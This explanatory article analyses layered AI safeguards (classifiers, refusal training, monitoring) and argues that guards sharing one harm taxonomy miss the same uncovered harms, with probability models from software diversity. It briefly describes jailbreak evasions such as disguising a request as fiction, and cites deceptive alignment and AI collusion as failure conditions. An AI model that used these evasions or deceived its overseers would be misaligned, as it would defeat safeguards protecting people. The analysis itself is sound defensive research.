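# Specification diversity and implementation diversity in AI safeguard stacks

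## Safeguard stacks and the two kinds of diversity

A safeguard stack is the set of protections, called layers, that a developer places around one AI model to keep people from using it to do harm. Developers use several layers because they expect each one to make mistakes and hope that another will stop the harmful requests it misses. Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft controls call this approach defence in depth. How much it improves safety depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes. Two layers can make the same mistakes because they work in the same way, or because their developers gave them the same things to look for.

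### One request, four layers

Suppose a man pastes forty public posts by his former partner into a chatbot and, without giving a reason, asks for her weekly routine, including which gym she uses, on which evenings, and how she gets home.

His request first meets an input classifier, usually a small model that either blocks the prompt or passes it to the main model. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in 2025, it placed such classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs. It trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, to detect a narrow class of information in that field. A classifier built for that purpose would have no basis for flagging the man's request.

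The next layer is the main model, which developers train to decline harmful requests. It can answer, refuse or help only in part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats this refusal training as one layer of the stack, and OpenAI tests it without the production safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, leaving about one in twelve for the other layers, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

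If the model answers, an output classifier reads the answer and decides whether the user may see it. Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy includes an October 2024 plan for this classifier to update its score as the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), so that it need not wait for the whole answer. Reading the answer helps because an answer can look more suspicious than the material it draws on. Forty posts about coffee and exercise look harmless, but a timetable of one woman's evenings compiled from them is much more conspicuous.

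Usage monitoring works afterwards, with more time and context. In the 2024 plan, a cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Decisions at this layer often concern an account rather than a single text, such as whether a human should review the account or the developer should close it. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes banning users who request dangerous biological content and, in extreme cases, possibly reporting them to the police. If the man comes back the next day to ask about his former partner's new car, monitoring may connect the two requests, which a classifier that reads one prompt at a time cannot do.

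Some requests skip a layer by design. Anthropic allows some users to work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict.

### Why the layers have to fail separately

The arithmetic in favour of stacking safeguards assumes that they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail one time in ten, where harm requires all ten to fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If all ten fail on exactly the same occasions, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single protection.

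Dung and Mai then ask how far real techniques are from that second case. They compare seven techniques for making a model safe, including training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, debate between two AI systems before a human judge, and direct changes to a model's internal representations. They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, or collusion between AI systems. They judge that three techniques that fit easily into today's training methods (human feedback, AI feedback, and the supervision of a strong model by a weaker one) share five of the seven conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

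Dung and Mai base these judgements on reasoning, not experiments, and call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which humans break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as not vulnerable to deception, but the text does not rule that vulnerability out. They also study ways of aligning a model, whereas a safeguard stack consists mostly of checks around the model. Their analysis still shows how techniques with different names can fail under the same condition because they depend on something in common. In a safeguard stack, one possible common dependency is the definition of harm.

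### What a layer looks for and how it looks

A layer's specification defines what it should catch. It may be a written policy, a set of rules for the people who label training data, or the labelled examples themselves. Often it is a harm taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories that developers use to label data and to train and test safeguards. A layer's implementation consists of its architecture, weights (the numbers set by training), training method, vendor and detection technique. Layers have specification diversity when they differ in what they are meant to catch, and implementation diversity when they differ in how they catch it.

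Implementations can differ a great deal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies defences against jailbreaks. One is a guard model, a model trained to judge whether a prompt, response or action is unsafe. This one has 8 billion parameters and classifies text against a safety policy. Two other defences are linear probes, which read the protected model's internal states directly. Another is a simple statistic about unusual tokens and involves no model.

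Specifications can differ even when the model is the same. A policy-conditioned guard is a guard model that takes the policy it should apply as input when it runs. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one whose default taxonomy has 8 main dimensions, 27 secondary categories and more than 80 fine-grained types of risk. An operator can replace that default with a subset of it, a narrower or wider version of the existing rules, or new rules for a particular field. The two kinds of diversity can therefore vary separately, which gives four arrangements.

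| | Same specification | Different specifications |
|---|---|---|
| **Same implementation** | **Identical copies.** Two servers run the same guard with the same policy on every prompt. | **One policy-conditioned guard, several policies.** The same guard reads the man's request twice, once with a privacy policy and once with a policy on abuse between partners. |
| **Different implementations** | **Different models, one policy.** Guards from two vendors and the main model's refusal training all follow one list of prohibited content. | **Different models, different policies.** One vendor's guard checks prompts for privacy violations, while another vendor's model checks accounts for signs of fixation on one person. |

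Identical copies of a guard help when a server crashes but add little other protection. Different models under one policy can catch each other's errors, since a misspelling that causes one to misjudge a text may not affect another. Running one guard with several policies checks for more kinds of harm, but a weakness in the guard itself, such as poor Welsh, affects every run. Using different models with different policies gives both kinds of protection but costs more. Even then, the policies need to cover each other's gaps, since two policies with hardly a category in common may both leave out the tracking of a former partner.

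In practice, the rows and columns are matters of degree. A change of vendor is weak evidence of a different implementation, because *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Two guards with different written policies may also behave as though they had the same one, since a guard's effective specification, the definition of harm that its behaviour shows, may differ from the one its developers wrote.

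OpenAI sets stricter thresholds for users under 18 in areas such as sexual content and eating disorders, and has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers risky. Both measures vary the definition of harm between users, but neither on its own makes two layers check the same user's request for different things.

### Three faults in the definition and one in the layer

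The man's request can get through because of a fault in the specification, and that fault can take three forms.

The simplest case is an omitted harm. The taxonomy has entries for threats, harassment and publishing someone's home address, but nobody thought to add one for working out a private person's movements. Every layer checks such a request against the taxonomy, finds no match and lets it pass.

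An ambiguous definition causes a different problem. Suppose the taxonomy prohibits "tracking a person without consent". One labeller takes that to mean following a phone's live location, while another thinks it includes piecing together someone's routine from her own published posts. Layers trained on their separate labels may disagree about a request to do the latter, so one may block it. If the same labellers prepared the data for every layer, all the layers will have learned the same reading.

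The taxonomy may instead cover the case but set the boundary in the wrong place. It allows analysis of publicly available information, a rule written with journalists and researchers in mind. The definition is clear and the layers apply it correctly, so all four let the woman's timetable through.

An implementation fault looks the same from outside. Suppose the taxonomy plainly prohibits building a profile of a private person's movements, but the input classifier misses the request because the man has disguised it as a puzzle about a character in a novel. The definition is right, but the classifier has misapplied it. A second model applying the same definition has a real chance of catching the request.

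If the layers follow their specification exactly, none of them will catch a harm it omits or a boundary it puts in the wrong place. Making the layers more accurate does not help, and may even hurt slightly, since a less accurate classifier might have blocked the request by mistake. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar recognition in the car industry. Engineers had long looked for breakdowns and assumed that a system working as intended was safe, but they now also ask whether the intended function is itself safe.

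Actual taxonomies contain wording that could lead to these faults. OpenAI's taxonomy for biological threats places "meaningfully uplifting" help with self-replicating agents in a high-risk category and general explanations that would not "directly empower" someone to do laboratory work in a low-risk one. Reasonable people could disagree about "meaningfully" and "directly", and a boundary fault would lie somewhere along the line between the two categories. Any definition that leaves room for vaccine research has to draw such a line, so the potential for disagreement does not show that OpenAI drew it badly.

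A specification gap is a real harm that the specification omits or wrongly permits. Harm that the shared specification names is covered harm, and harm that falls in a gap is uncovered harm. Developers may disagree about what is wrongly permitted. The woman herself might paste in the same posts to see how much she has revealed, and a developer who permits the analysis for her sake knowingly accepts a risk. Whether that is a gap depends on how one weighs her use against his.

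### Many programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem decades before guard models existed. In N-version programming, proposed in the 1970s, several teams independently write programs from one specification, and the system compares or votes on their outputs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among the method's uses. The method assumes that separate teams will make different mistakes, so their programs will seldom fail together. A stronger version of this assumption is that the failures are statistically independent. Some projects add forced diversity, requiring the versions to differ in stated ways, such as programming language.

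A mistake in the specification gets past these precautions. If the document omits a condition, every team that follows it faithfully will omit the condition too, and the vote will be unanimous and wrong. The failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause is a common-mode failure. (McDermid and his colleagues use the term more narrowly, for parts that fail in the same way at the same time, and speak of a common cause when one event such as a flood disables several parts.)

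Bishop contrasts software diversity with an older practice of protecting a plant with subsystems that have different functions. His example is a nuclear reactor with shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment. The rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The boron in the water also absorbs neutrons, but it reaches the core by another route and does not depend on the rods moving. The containment acts on radioactive material that has escaped from the core rather than on the reaction, and holds it in even if no one foresaw the accident that released it.

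If the input classifier, the model's refusal training, the output classifier and the monitoring system all test whether a text falls under the same taxonomy, then in this respect they are closer to four programs written from one specification than to the reactor. The stack can still look like the reactor because its layers act at different moments and on different material.

### The claim and what would count against it

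This leads to the claim under examination, that different models sharing one definition of harm will fail together on the harms that definition leaves out. The result is a joint miss, a harmful case that every layer lets through. Even if the claim is true, different models can still be very useful against harms the definition covers, where one can catch what another has misjudged.

This claim could be false. The most direct evidence against it would be guards that regularly stop harms no one listed for them. Most guard models start as language models that have learned a lot about human cruelty before they are trained on a taxonomy of harms, and some of that knowledge may survive the later training. If so, their effective specifications are wider than the written one, and if different guards catch different unlisted harms, a stack of them would catch even more.

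Evidence could also come from layers built on different readings of the same faulty document. Bishop reports that in the Project on Diverse Software, three teams wrote reactor protection programs, and five faults caused by flawed requirements appeared in only one program. When layers have different gaps like this, one layer can catch a case that another misses.

One could accept the claim but object that it matters little, because most joint misses in practice may involve harm that the policies cover and have some other common cause. McDermid and colleagues expect two "different" models trained on the same data to have similar limitations. All the defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* protect the same model, and the study leaves open whether this makes them fail together. If causes like these account for most joint misses, rewriting the policies would change little.

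*Poly-Guard* (2025), which uses test categories drawn from official platform safety policies, found that the performance of guard models varied substantially across risk categories and safety rules. Average scores cannot show whether this variation comes from gaps in what developers specified the guards should catch or from differences in how well the guards catch it. To tell the two apart, a tester needs harmful cases that the shared specification does not cover, comparable cases that it does cover, and a record of how each layer handled each case.

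## How one harm taxonomy reaches every layer

A harm taxonomy usually starts as a short list. Developers then use it to write policies, label examples, train classifiers, set thresholds, build tests and brief the people who try to break the system. A category missing from the list can stay missing through all of these steps, as in the earlier example, where the list had no entry for working out a private person's movements.

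### From the list to the training data

The policy text turns each category on the list into a rule with a definition and exceptions. A missing category gets no rule, so the outcome depends on how the policy treats content it doesn't cover. Two recent guards allow such content. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard model for Russian and English. Under its built-in policy, the model answers "unsafe" when a text matches a listed harm or attack, and "safe" otherwise. The guard in *SingGuard* may also label a risk "safe" if the active policy does not cover it. Operators have a good reason to want this, since they could not predict what a guard would block if it went beyond its policy. But it also means that the policy permits any harm left off the list by mistake.

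Labelling instructions restate the policy so that a person or a model can apply it to examples. A labeller who reads the man's request for his former partner's weekly routine finds no matching category and marks the request safe, even if it disturbs her. This makes the omission worse, because a policy that didn't mention tracking people has now produced a training example that teaches a model to allow such requests.

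If a developer has a model write synthetic examples for each harm category, a category missing from the taxonomy gets no harmful examples. The layer then learns nothing about the man's request, which may do less damage than learning that the request is harmless.

Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content show how one document can supply the data for two layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a set of written rules listing restricted and permitted content. In their chemical-weapons example, restricted content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training writes queries across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A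 second step filters out accidental refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples and combine them with known jailbreaks. These changes keep each example's meaning, so they add new ways of asking for the listed harms but no new harms.

The researchers train both the input and output classifiers on this material. The two classifiers read different text and learn in different ways, but the same constitution defines harm for both. Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The comparison fits a disguised request to purify a restricted chemical, which the output classifier may recognise after the input classifier has missed it. It doesn't fit a harm that the constitution leaves out, because both classifiers then have the same gap.

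Anthropic later changed much of the implementation but still trained its classifiers on synthetic data from a CBRN constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, and adds a less compute-intensive classifier to screen all traffic first. It also reports that linear probes on the main model's internal states seem to pick up signals that the other classifiers miss, so different implementations do help within the field the constitution covers. Because Anthropic built these classifiers only for that field, and not to stop someone from tracking a former partner, they are evidence of how a definition spreads but not that the definition is mistaken.

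Many developers build their training data from existing labelled datasets. Oblakov and colleagues assembled 464,092 training examples, mostly from such datasets, and kept the labels that came with them. They made 47,421 of these by disguising labelled text, for instance by swapping characters, and another 19,398 by wrapping harmful requests in jailbreak templates. Every variant kept the label of its original. A labeller's decision can therefore shape a guard whose developers never discussed the case with her, and labellers often disagree. Oblakov and colleagues cite agreement of about 74% for Aegis, a safety dataset that other guards also use.

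A category can also be on the list but have very few training examples. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training set has 7,621 examples labelled as cybercrime but only 31 labelled as Nazi propaganda. Most of its unsafe examples have no category label, so the true number of Nazi propaganda examples may be higher, but the list of categories doesn't show whether it is.

Other developers relabel outside data to fit their own taxonomy. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that uses the taxonomy of S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark. When its developers relabelled examples from many sources under that taxonomy, some changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. They filtered out a portion of these, about 10% of the data, so that the model would learn a more consistent standard. Some of the conflicts were probably labelling errors. But an example that another dataset marks unsafe and S-Eval's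 taxonomy marks safe could also point to a harm that S-Eval omits, and deleting the example removes that evidence. SingGuard's developers instead have several models relabel such examples, but those models apply SingGuard's own guideline, and the developers keep an example only when the models agree.

### Thresholds, tests and red teams

After training, a layer typically gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which the layer blocks text. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set the threshold of the first-stage classifier, which uses little compute, to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-team data. Neither method gives any weight to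 catching a harm outside the definition. The first may even discourage it slightly, because if WildChat contains a request like the man's, flagging it uses up part of the 0.1%.

If the developer built the test set from the same list, it cannot expose the omission. Suppose the test contains 1,000 harmful requests, all from listed categories, and the stack stops 950. It scores 95% whether it would stop every request to track a former partner or none of them. A test ten times as large would make that estimate more precise but would still leave out the tracking requests. If a tracking request does appear in the test, it will be among the harmless examples, so blocking it will count as a false alarm and lower the guard's score.

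Published results suggest that a guard scores higher on a test that shares its definitions of harm, although other explanations are possible. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and answers with human harm labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For the version trained on the labels alone, F1 rose from 64.5 to 83.7 on the BeaverTails test but fell from 77.2 to 75.6 on a test built around OpenAI's moderation guidelines. It also rose by 12.6 and 1.2 points on two other tests, so some of what the model learned applied beyond BeaverTails. Still, the largest gain was on the test whose labels came from the same source as the training data.

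Results on S-Eval are similar. Oblakov and colleagues compared fifteen guards on it. The two YuFeng-XGuard models caught 81% and 79% of the harmful requests in its basic set, and no other guard caught more than 73%. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots, at least four other guards scored higher than either of them. YuFeng-XGuard's developers had adopted S-Eval's taxonomy and used its data as a foundation for training. The models may have done well on S-Eval because they were trained on its definitions or its style of question. They may also just be good guards, since the larger one had the best overall score in the comparison.

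A test written from a different list of harms can expose an omission in a guard's taxonomy. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers tested it on extremism, copyright infringement and military conflict, none of which had a category in the training data. SingGuard's developers report results on 35 outside datasets. Their own benchmark, like the guard's default taxonomy, has three levels and more than 80 risk types, so a good score on it is weaker evidence of how the guard handles harms outside that taxonomy.

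The last step is the brief for the red team, who look for ways past the safeguards. In the exercise Sharma and colleagues report, Anthropic asked participants to get answers to ten harmful CBRN questions and tied their pay to how many they obtained. The later exercises used eight questions, also about CBRN. Automated attacks had the same limits, because the model that generated them took its forbidden requests from the constitution's synthetic data. A participant who found a harmful request in another field had no reason to report it. This narrow scope suited Anthropic's purpose in these exercises, but a red team with a similar brief for a general-purpose stack would spend thousands of hours testing only the harms its developers had already thought of.

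### How much guard models share

A developer who buys guards from several vendors may still get much the same definition of harm, because vendors borrow lists, models and data from one another.

Developers most often use the hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, as their common reference. Guard developers cite its categories by code, from S1 to S14. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checks images as well as text, gives one of these codes with its verdict, such as S1 for violent crimes. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has fourteen published categories of its own, which its developers match to S1 (violent crime), S2 (non-violent crime), S9 (weapons), S10 (hate), S11 (self-harm), S12 (sexual content) and S13 (elections). They match cybercrime to both S2 and S14.

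None of the fourteen categories matches S3 to S8. The guard does not necessarily have six gaps, because its policy text mentions child sexual abuse material, illegal handling of personal data and abuse of intellectual property under broader headings. The matching also hides detail within S2, which includes drugs, financial crime and child labour. A guard that did badly on child labour could still have a respectable S2 score.

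Some guards start from another guard's weights. Aegis Guard is a further-trained version of Llama Guard, and Wen and colleagues built a guard on Llama Guard 3. A descendant can behave very differently from its parent. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the original Llama Guard averaged an F1 of 43.5 over four datasets, while the two versions of Aegis Guard averaged 62.1 and 64.5. Further training can change a guard's effective specification, so a shared ancestor is a reason to check for shared gaps but doesn't prove they exist.

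Shared data are harder to spot than shared weights, since a buyer seldom sees the training set. Wen and colleagues, for example, used the BeaverTails dataset and list Llama Guard 2 among the earlier projects that used it. YuFeng-XGuard's developers translated it into other languages and kept the original labels, removing the cases where a checking model disagreed. Their guard officially follows S-Eval and the Llama Guard models follow other lists, but both were trained partly on some of the same people's labels for the same conversations.

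### Where the lists differ

The taxonomies still differ considerably. The table lists six of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's categories with the nearest entries in four other taxonomies. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers supplied the matches to MLCommons and Aegis, while the matches to S-Eval and SingGuard are based on the published category descriptions.

| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | MLCommons | Aegis | S-Eval, used by YuFeng-XGuard | SingGuard |
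|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Weapons (S9) | Guns and illegal weapons | Dangerous weapons | Two categories, one for illegal weapons and one for weapons of mass destruction |
| Drugs | Non-violent crime (S2) | Controlled substances | Drug crimes | One risk type under non-violent crime |
| Financial crime | Non-violent crime (S2) | Fraud and deception | Economic crimes | One risk type under non-violent crime |
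| Child-labour exploitation | Non-violent crime (S2) | No direct match | Abuse and exploitation of minors | No entry by name |
| Politics | Elections (S13) | Political content and misinformation | No entry by name; social disruption is the nearest | A main dimension with five categories |
| Nazi propaganda | Hate (S10) | Hate | Extremist ideological trends | Risk types under hate speech |

Other categories appear in only one of the three lists that developers published in full or nearly in full (HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers withhold one category). SingGuard's taxonomy has a main dimension for animal abuse, with separate entries for protected species, other animals and cruelty as entertainment. S-Eval has an entry for unethical science, such as irresponsible genetic engineering, and three for unqualified advice on money, medicine and law. The closest entries to those three in SingGuard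 are for health and financial misinformation, which would not obviously cover a confident and mostly correct answer about someone's chest pain.

Differences like these could matter for the woman whose posts the man pasted into the chatbot. SingGuard's taxonomy includes persistent cyberstalking, techniques for surveillance and tracking, and "doxing and consolidated exposure", which nearly describes a timetable compiled from forty posts. S-Eval has a privacy category, but its examples are contact details, home addresses and financial data. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's policy mentions illegal operations on personal data, and reading someone's public posts may not be illegal. A stack that used all three definitions would have a better chance of stopping the request than one that used only S-Eval's or only HiveTraceGuard-Pro's. This judgement is based on the wording of the definitions, and the guards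 may behave differently in practice.

A harm taxonomy with more categories is not always better. SingGuard's political categories include insults and malicious caricature aimed at public officials, "distortion" of sensitive historical events, and advocacy of fundamental change to a political system. Many developers would leave these out on purpose because they think blocking political speech is itself a harm, so they would not consider the omission a specification gap.

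### What company policies covered in 2024

An older comparison, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), covers the kinds of documents many taxonomies start from: eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and sixteen policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line, extracted each risk a document named, and grouped the risks from the bottom up. They did this without language models to avoid introducing invented content. The resulting taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from broadest to most specific.

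Companies agreed most about attacks on computer systems. The researchers sorted the company documents into thirteen sets, and more than ten covered threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. Only six explicitly covered the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Some risks appeared in only one company's documents. For example, using a model for unlicensed accounting work and using one for misleading claims of expertise in government services appeared only in Google's policy for its Gemma models.

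Company policies differed partly because the companies worked under different laws. DeepSeek, the only company in the group that served the European Union, the United States and China, had policies covering the largest share of the 45 third-level categories. The researchers think some of the Chinese categories, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. Policies also changed quickly. OpenAI's 2023 usage policy treated system and operational risks in detail, but its 2024 replacement was much more general.

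These documents list what users may not do, and a company's classifiers may screen for more or less than its terms prohibit. *AIR 2024* warns that a policy's coverage does not measure a company's safety work. But the comparison shows that in 2024 each company's list left out risks that some other company or government had named. A developer could have started looking for gaps in its own list by reading the others.

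### What a shared taxonomy is good for

Many researchers have good reasons for wanting developers to share a taxonomy, and the most practical is testing. To compare thirty-five guards on forty-four datasets, Oblakov and colleagues reduced every verdict to safe or unsafe. That shows which guard makes fewer mistakes overall. With common categories, a buyer could also learn that one guard is weak on fraud and another on self-harm, and choose a pair that compensate for each other. Shared definitions of harm can thus help a developer find useful implementation diversity.

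Common terms also help people report problems. If one company files an incident under "harassment" and another files a similar one under "privacy", a regulator may not notice that the two belong together. *AIR 2024* argues for a common language between governments, companies and researchers for this reason. It also notes that government documents tend to name broad social risks and miss narrower ones that company policies include, such as a model that encourages self-harm. A taxonomy that combines both kinds of document has fewer omissions than either, so a company that adopts it may get a better list than it would have written alone. YuFeng-XGuard's developers gave a related reason for choosing S-Eval, namely that a new standard of their own might introduce its own biases and inconsistencies.

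Sharing also saves labour. Human labels are expensive, and a small team could hardly produce half a million of them, so reuse makes guards possible for languages and uses that large companies neglect. Within one company, a single constitution saves work each time the definition changes. Sharma and colleagues stress that developers can respond to a new threat by editing the rules, generating new data and retraining. If Anthropic added a rule on tracking private people to its constitution, it could use that rule to retrain both classifiers, while a developer with four separately written definitions would have to find and fix the omission in each.

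This last benefit depends on someone noticing the omission. When the tests and the red team's brief come from the same list as the training data, the first person to notice it is likely to be outside the company, and may well be the woman in the timetable.

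## The probability that every layer misses

Dung and Mai's example covered protections that fail independently and protections that always fail together. A real stack lies somewhere between these extremes. In the 1980s, software engineers modeled how often programs written separately from one specification would fail on the same input, which gave a way to calculate where a stack lies. Their models show that separate development does not make failures independent, even when the teams have no contact.

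### Why separate teams still fail together

Suppose many teams each write a program to the same specification. Nearly all the programs handle the easy inputs correctly, but a few hard inputs cause many of them to fail. Let t(x) be the proportion of programs that fail on input x. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built their model on this proportion, which later researchers call the difficulty of the input.

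Now pick two of the programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability t(x). Because the teams worked separately, both fail with probability t(x) × t(x), so on any one known input the failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next. The probability that matters is therefore the average of t(x)² over all inputs, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. If E stands for that kind of average and Var for the variance, then:

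P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

The first term, E[t]², is the product of the two programs' failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless practically every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the two programs fail together more often than this product implies.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Someone tosses both under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Under the first condition each coin has a 40% chance of tails, and under the second a 60% chance. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one tail makes it more likely that the second condition applies.

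The difference can be much larger than one percentage point in 26. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs. One makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure, while the other four are rare and each cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a 0.0034% chance that two programs fail together. The true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high, so the second program prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

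Very reliable programs have the same problem, since their rare failures can still be concentrated on the same few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If such programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, it takes seventeen programs to achieve that failure rate.

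This reasoning does not depend on the parts being programs. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) extends a similar model of redundant hardware, and the same algebra applies to guard models that miss some harmful requests more often than others.

### Two methods of development

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different methods, A and B, which might use different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes:

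P(both fail) = E[tA]E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are harder than average for A also tend to be harder than average for B, and negative when they tend to be easier than average for B. Suppose half of all harmful requests are in English and half in Welsh. Guard A misses a tenth of the Welsh requests and none of the English ones, and guard B does the reverse. Each guard misses 5% overall, so if their misses were independent, 0.25% of requests would get past both. None do, because the covariance of minus 0.25% cancels that figure.

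Failures caused by real faults can have negative covariance. Bishop describes pairs of faults in two reactor protection programs that never caused failures together. The first program always output a 1 when it was wrong and the second always output a 0, so they could not both be wrong on the same input. Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless saw no way for a developer to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project, and thought positive covariance more likely.

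Mixing methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Since (tA − tB)² is never negative, tA × tB is never more than the average of tA² and tB². The programs in a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the two unmixed pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either. Littlewood and Miller also have a result for larger systems in which one working program is enough. With five programs and three comparable methods, two programs from A, two from B and one from C should do better than three from A and one from each of the others.

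Methods are rarely equally good, however. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if B is much less reliable than A, an AB pair can be worse than an AA pair, even if most of B's failures are on inputs that A handles well. But two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can also beat a pair that includes the best method. To choose a pair, a developer needs to know how often each method fails and on which inputs.

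### What the teams share

Both models assume that the teams are completely isolated from each other. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, drop this assumption and consider random events that affect both developments, such as a clarification of the specification, a shared set of test cases or a change of deadline. These common influences can make failures correlated even on a single known input. The formula therefore gains a third term, the covariance that the common influences produce on each input, averaged over all inputs.

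A harm taxonomy that nobody has written yet is a common influence of this kind. Suppose its author has a 10% chance of forgetting to include the tracking of private people. A layer misses a request like the man's 5% of the time if the taxonomy lists that harm and 95% of the time if it does not. Two layers built on the same taxonomy then have a 9.25% chance of both missing the request. If each layer uses a taxonomy by a different author, and the two authors have the same habits but make independent omissions, the chance falls to 1.96%.

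This is an example of Salako and Strigini's first result. When two development processes are otherwise identical, replacing a common influence with two independent ones of the same kind never raises the expected rate of joint failure. Their second result extends this to different processes, if the influence affects both in the same direction, as a shorter deadline probably would. The third shows that mixing two equally good methods still helps, or at least does no harm, when the developments share influences.

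The first two results hold only if everything else stays the same. For example, cancelling a shared round of testing removes a common influence but probably makes both programs worse. The 1.96% figure also holds only if the two authors forget different things, which is doubtful when developers borrow so much from each other's lists and data.

A correction to a shared specification removes a likely cause of faults from every version at once. But if the manager writes it in answer to one team's question, it may also spread that team's view of the problem to all the others. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps engineers find mistakes in requirements. Salako and Strigini reply that developers can choose something between complete isolation and no diversity, and that some communication may improve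 each version enough to outweigh the loss of diversity. Their results do not give the size of either effect, which only experiments can measure.

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine how debugging makes individual software versions more reliable but may also make them less diverse. Retraining every safeguard layer on the same red-team findings might have both effects.

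Once the taxonomy exists, its omissions are no longer random. The difficulty function can then include them as cases that are hard for every layer built on that taxonomy. This allows a much simpler formula for a finished stack.

### A stack with a gap

Divide all the harmful cases that reach a stack into covered and uncovered harm. Let q be the share that is uncovered, m the rate at which each layer misses covered harm, and u the rate at which it misses uncovered harm. The stack blocks a case if any layer objects, so harm gets through only if all n layers miss it. If the layers' misses are independent within each of the two groups, then:

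P(joint miss) = (1 − q)mⁿ + quⁿ

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, use a sum of the same form for a nuclear reactor's two-channel protection system. They sort the demands on the system into types by the equipment needed to meet them. For each type, they multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, then add up the products, weighted by how common each type is.

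The invented values q = 0.02, m = 0.05 and u = 0.95 illustrate a stack whose taxonomy covers 98% of harmful cases and whose layers catch nearly everything in the taxonomy but very little outside it. Only tests on real guards could show how large u is in practice.

One layer misses 6.8% of harmful cases, with covered harm accounting for 4.9 percentage points. Three layers together miss 1.73%. A developer who assumed that layers fail independently would cube the 6.8% and expect 0.03%, which is too low by a factor of more than fifty. Six layers together still miss 1.47%.

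The second three layers achieve so little because the first three have already stopped almost all the covered harm. Only about one covered case in 8,000 gets past three layers, so 99% of the remaining harm is uncovered. Each additional layer catches only a twentieth of this uncovered harm, so the developer would need about fourteen more layers to halve it.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the same answer for two layers. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.46%, and the variance adds 1.59 percentage points, for a total of 2.05%. So a second layer misses 6.8% of all harmful cases but 30% of those the first layer missed.

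### Exchanging a good layer for a weaker one

Suppose one of the three layers is replaced with a guard built on another specification, and this guard misses 20% of the harm covered by the original taxonomy but only 30% of the harm that taxonomy leaves out. The stack's joint miss rate falls from 1.73% to 0.59%, even though the new guard on its own misses about 20% of harmful cases, three times as many as the layer it replaces. A buyer who compared the two on overall accuracy would reject the new guard.

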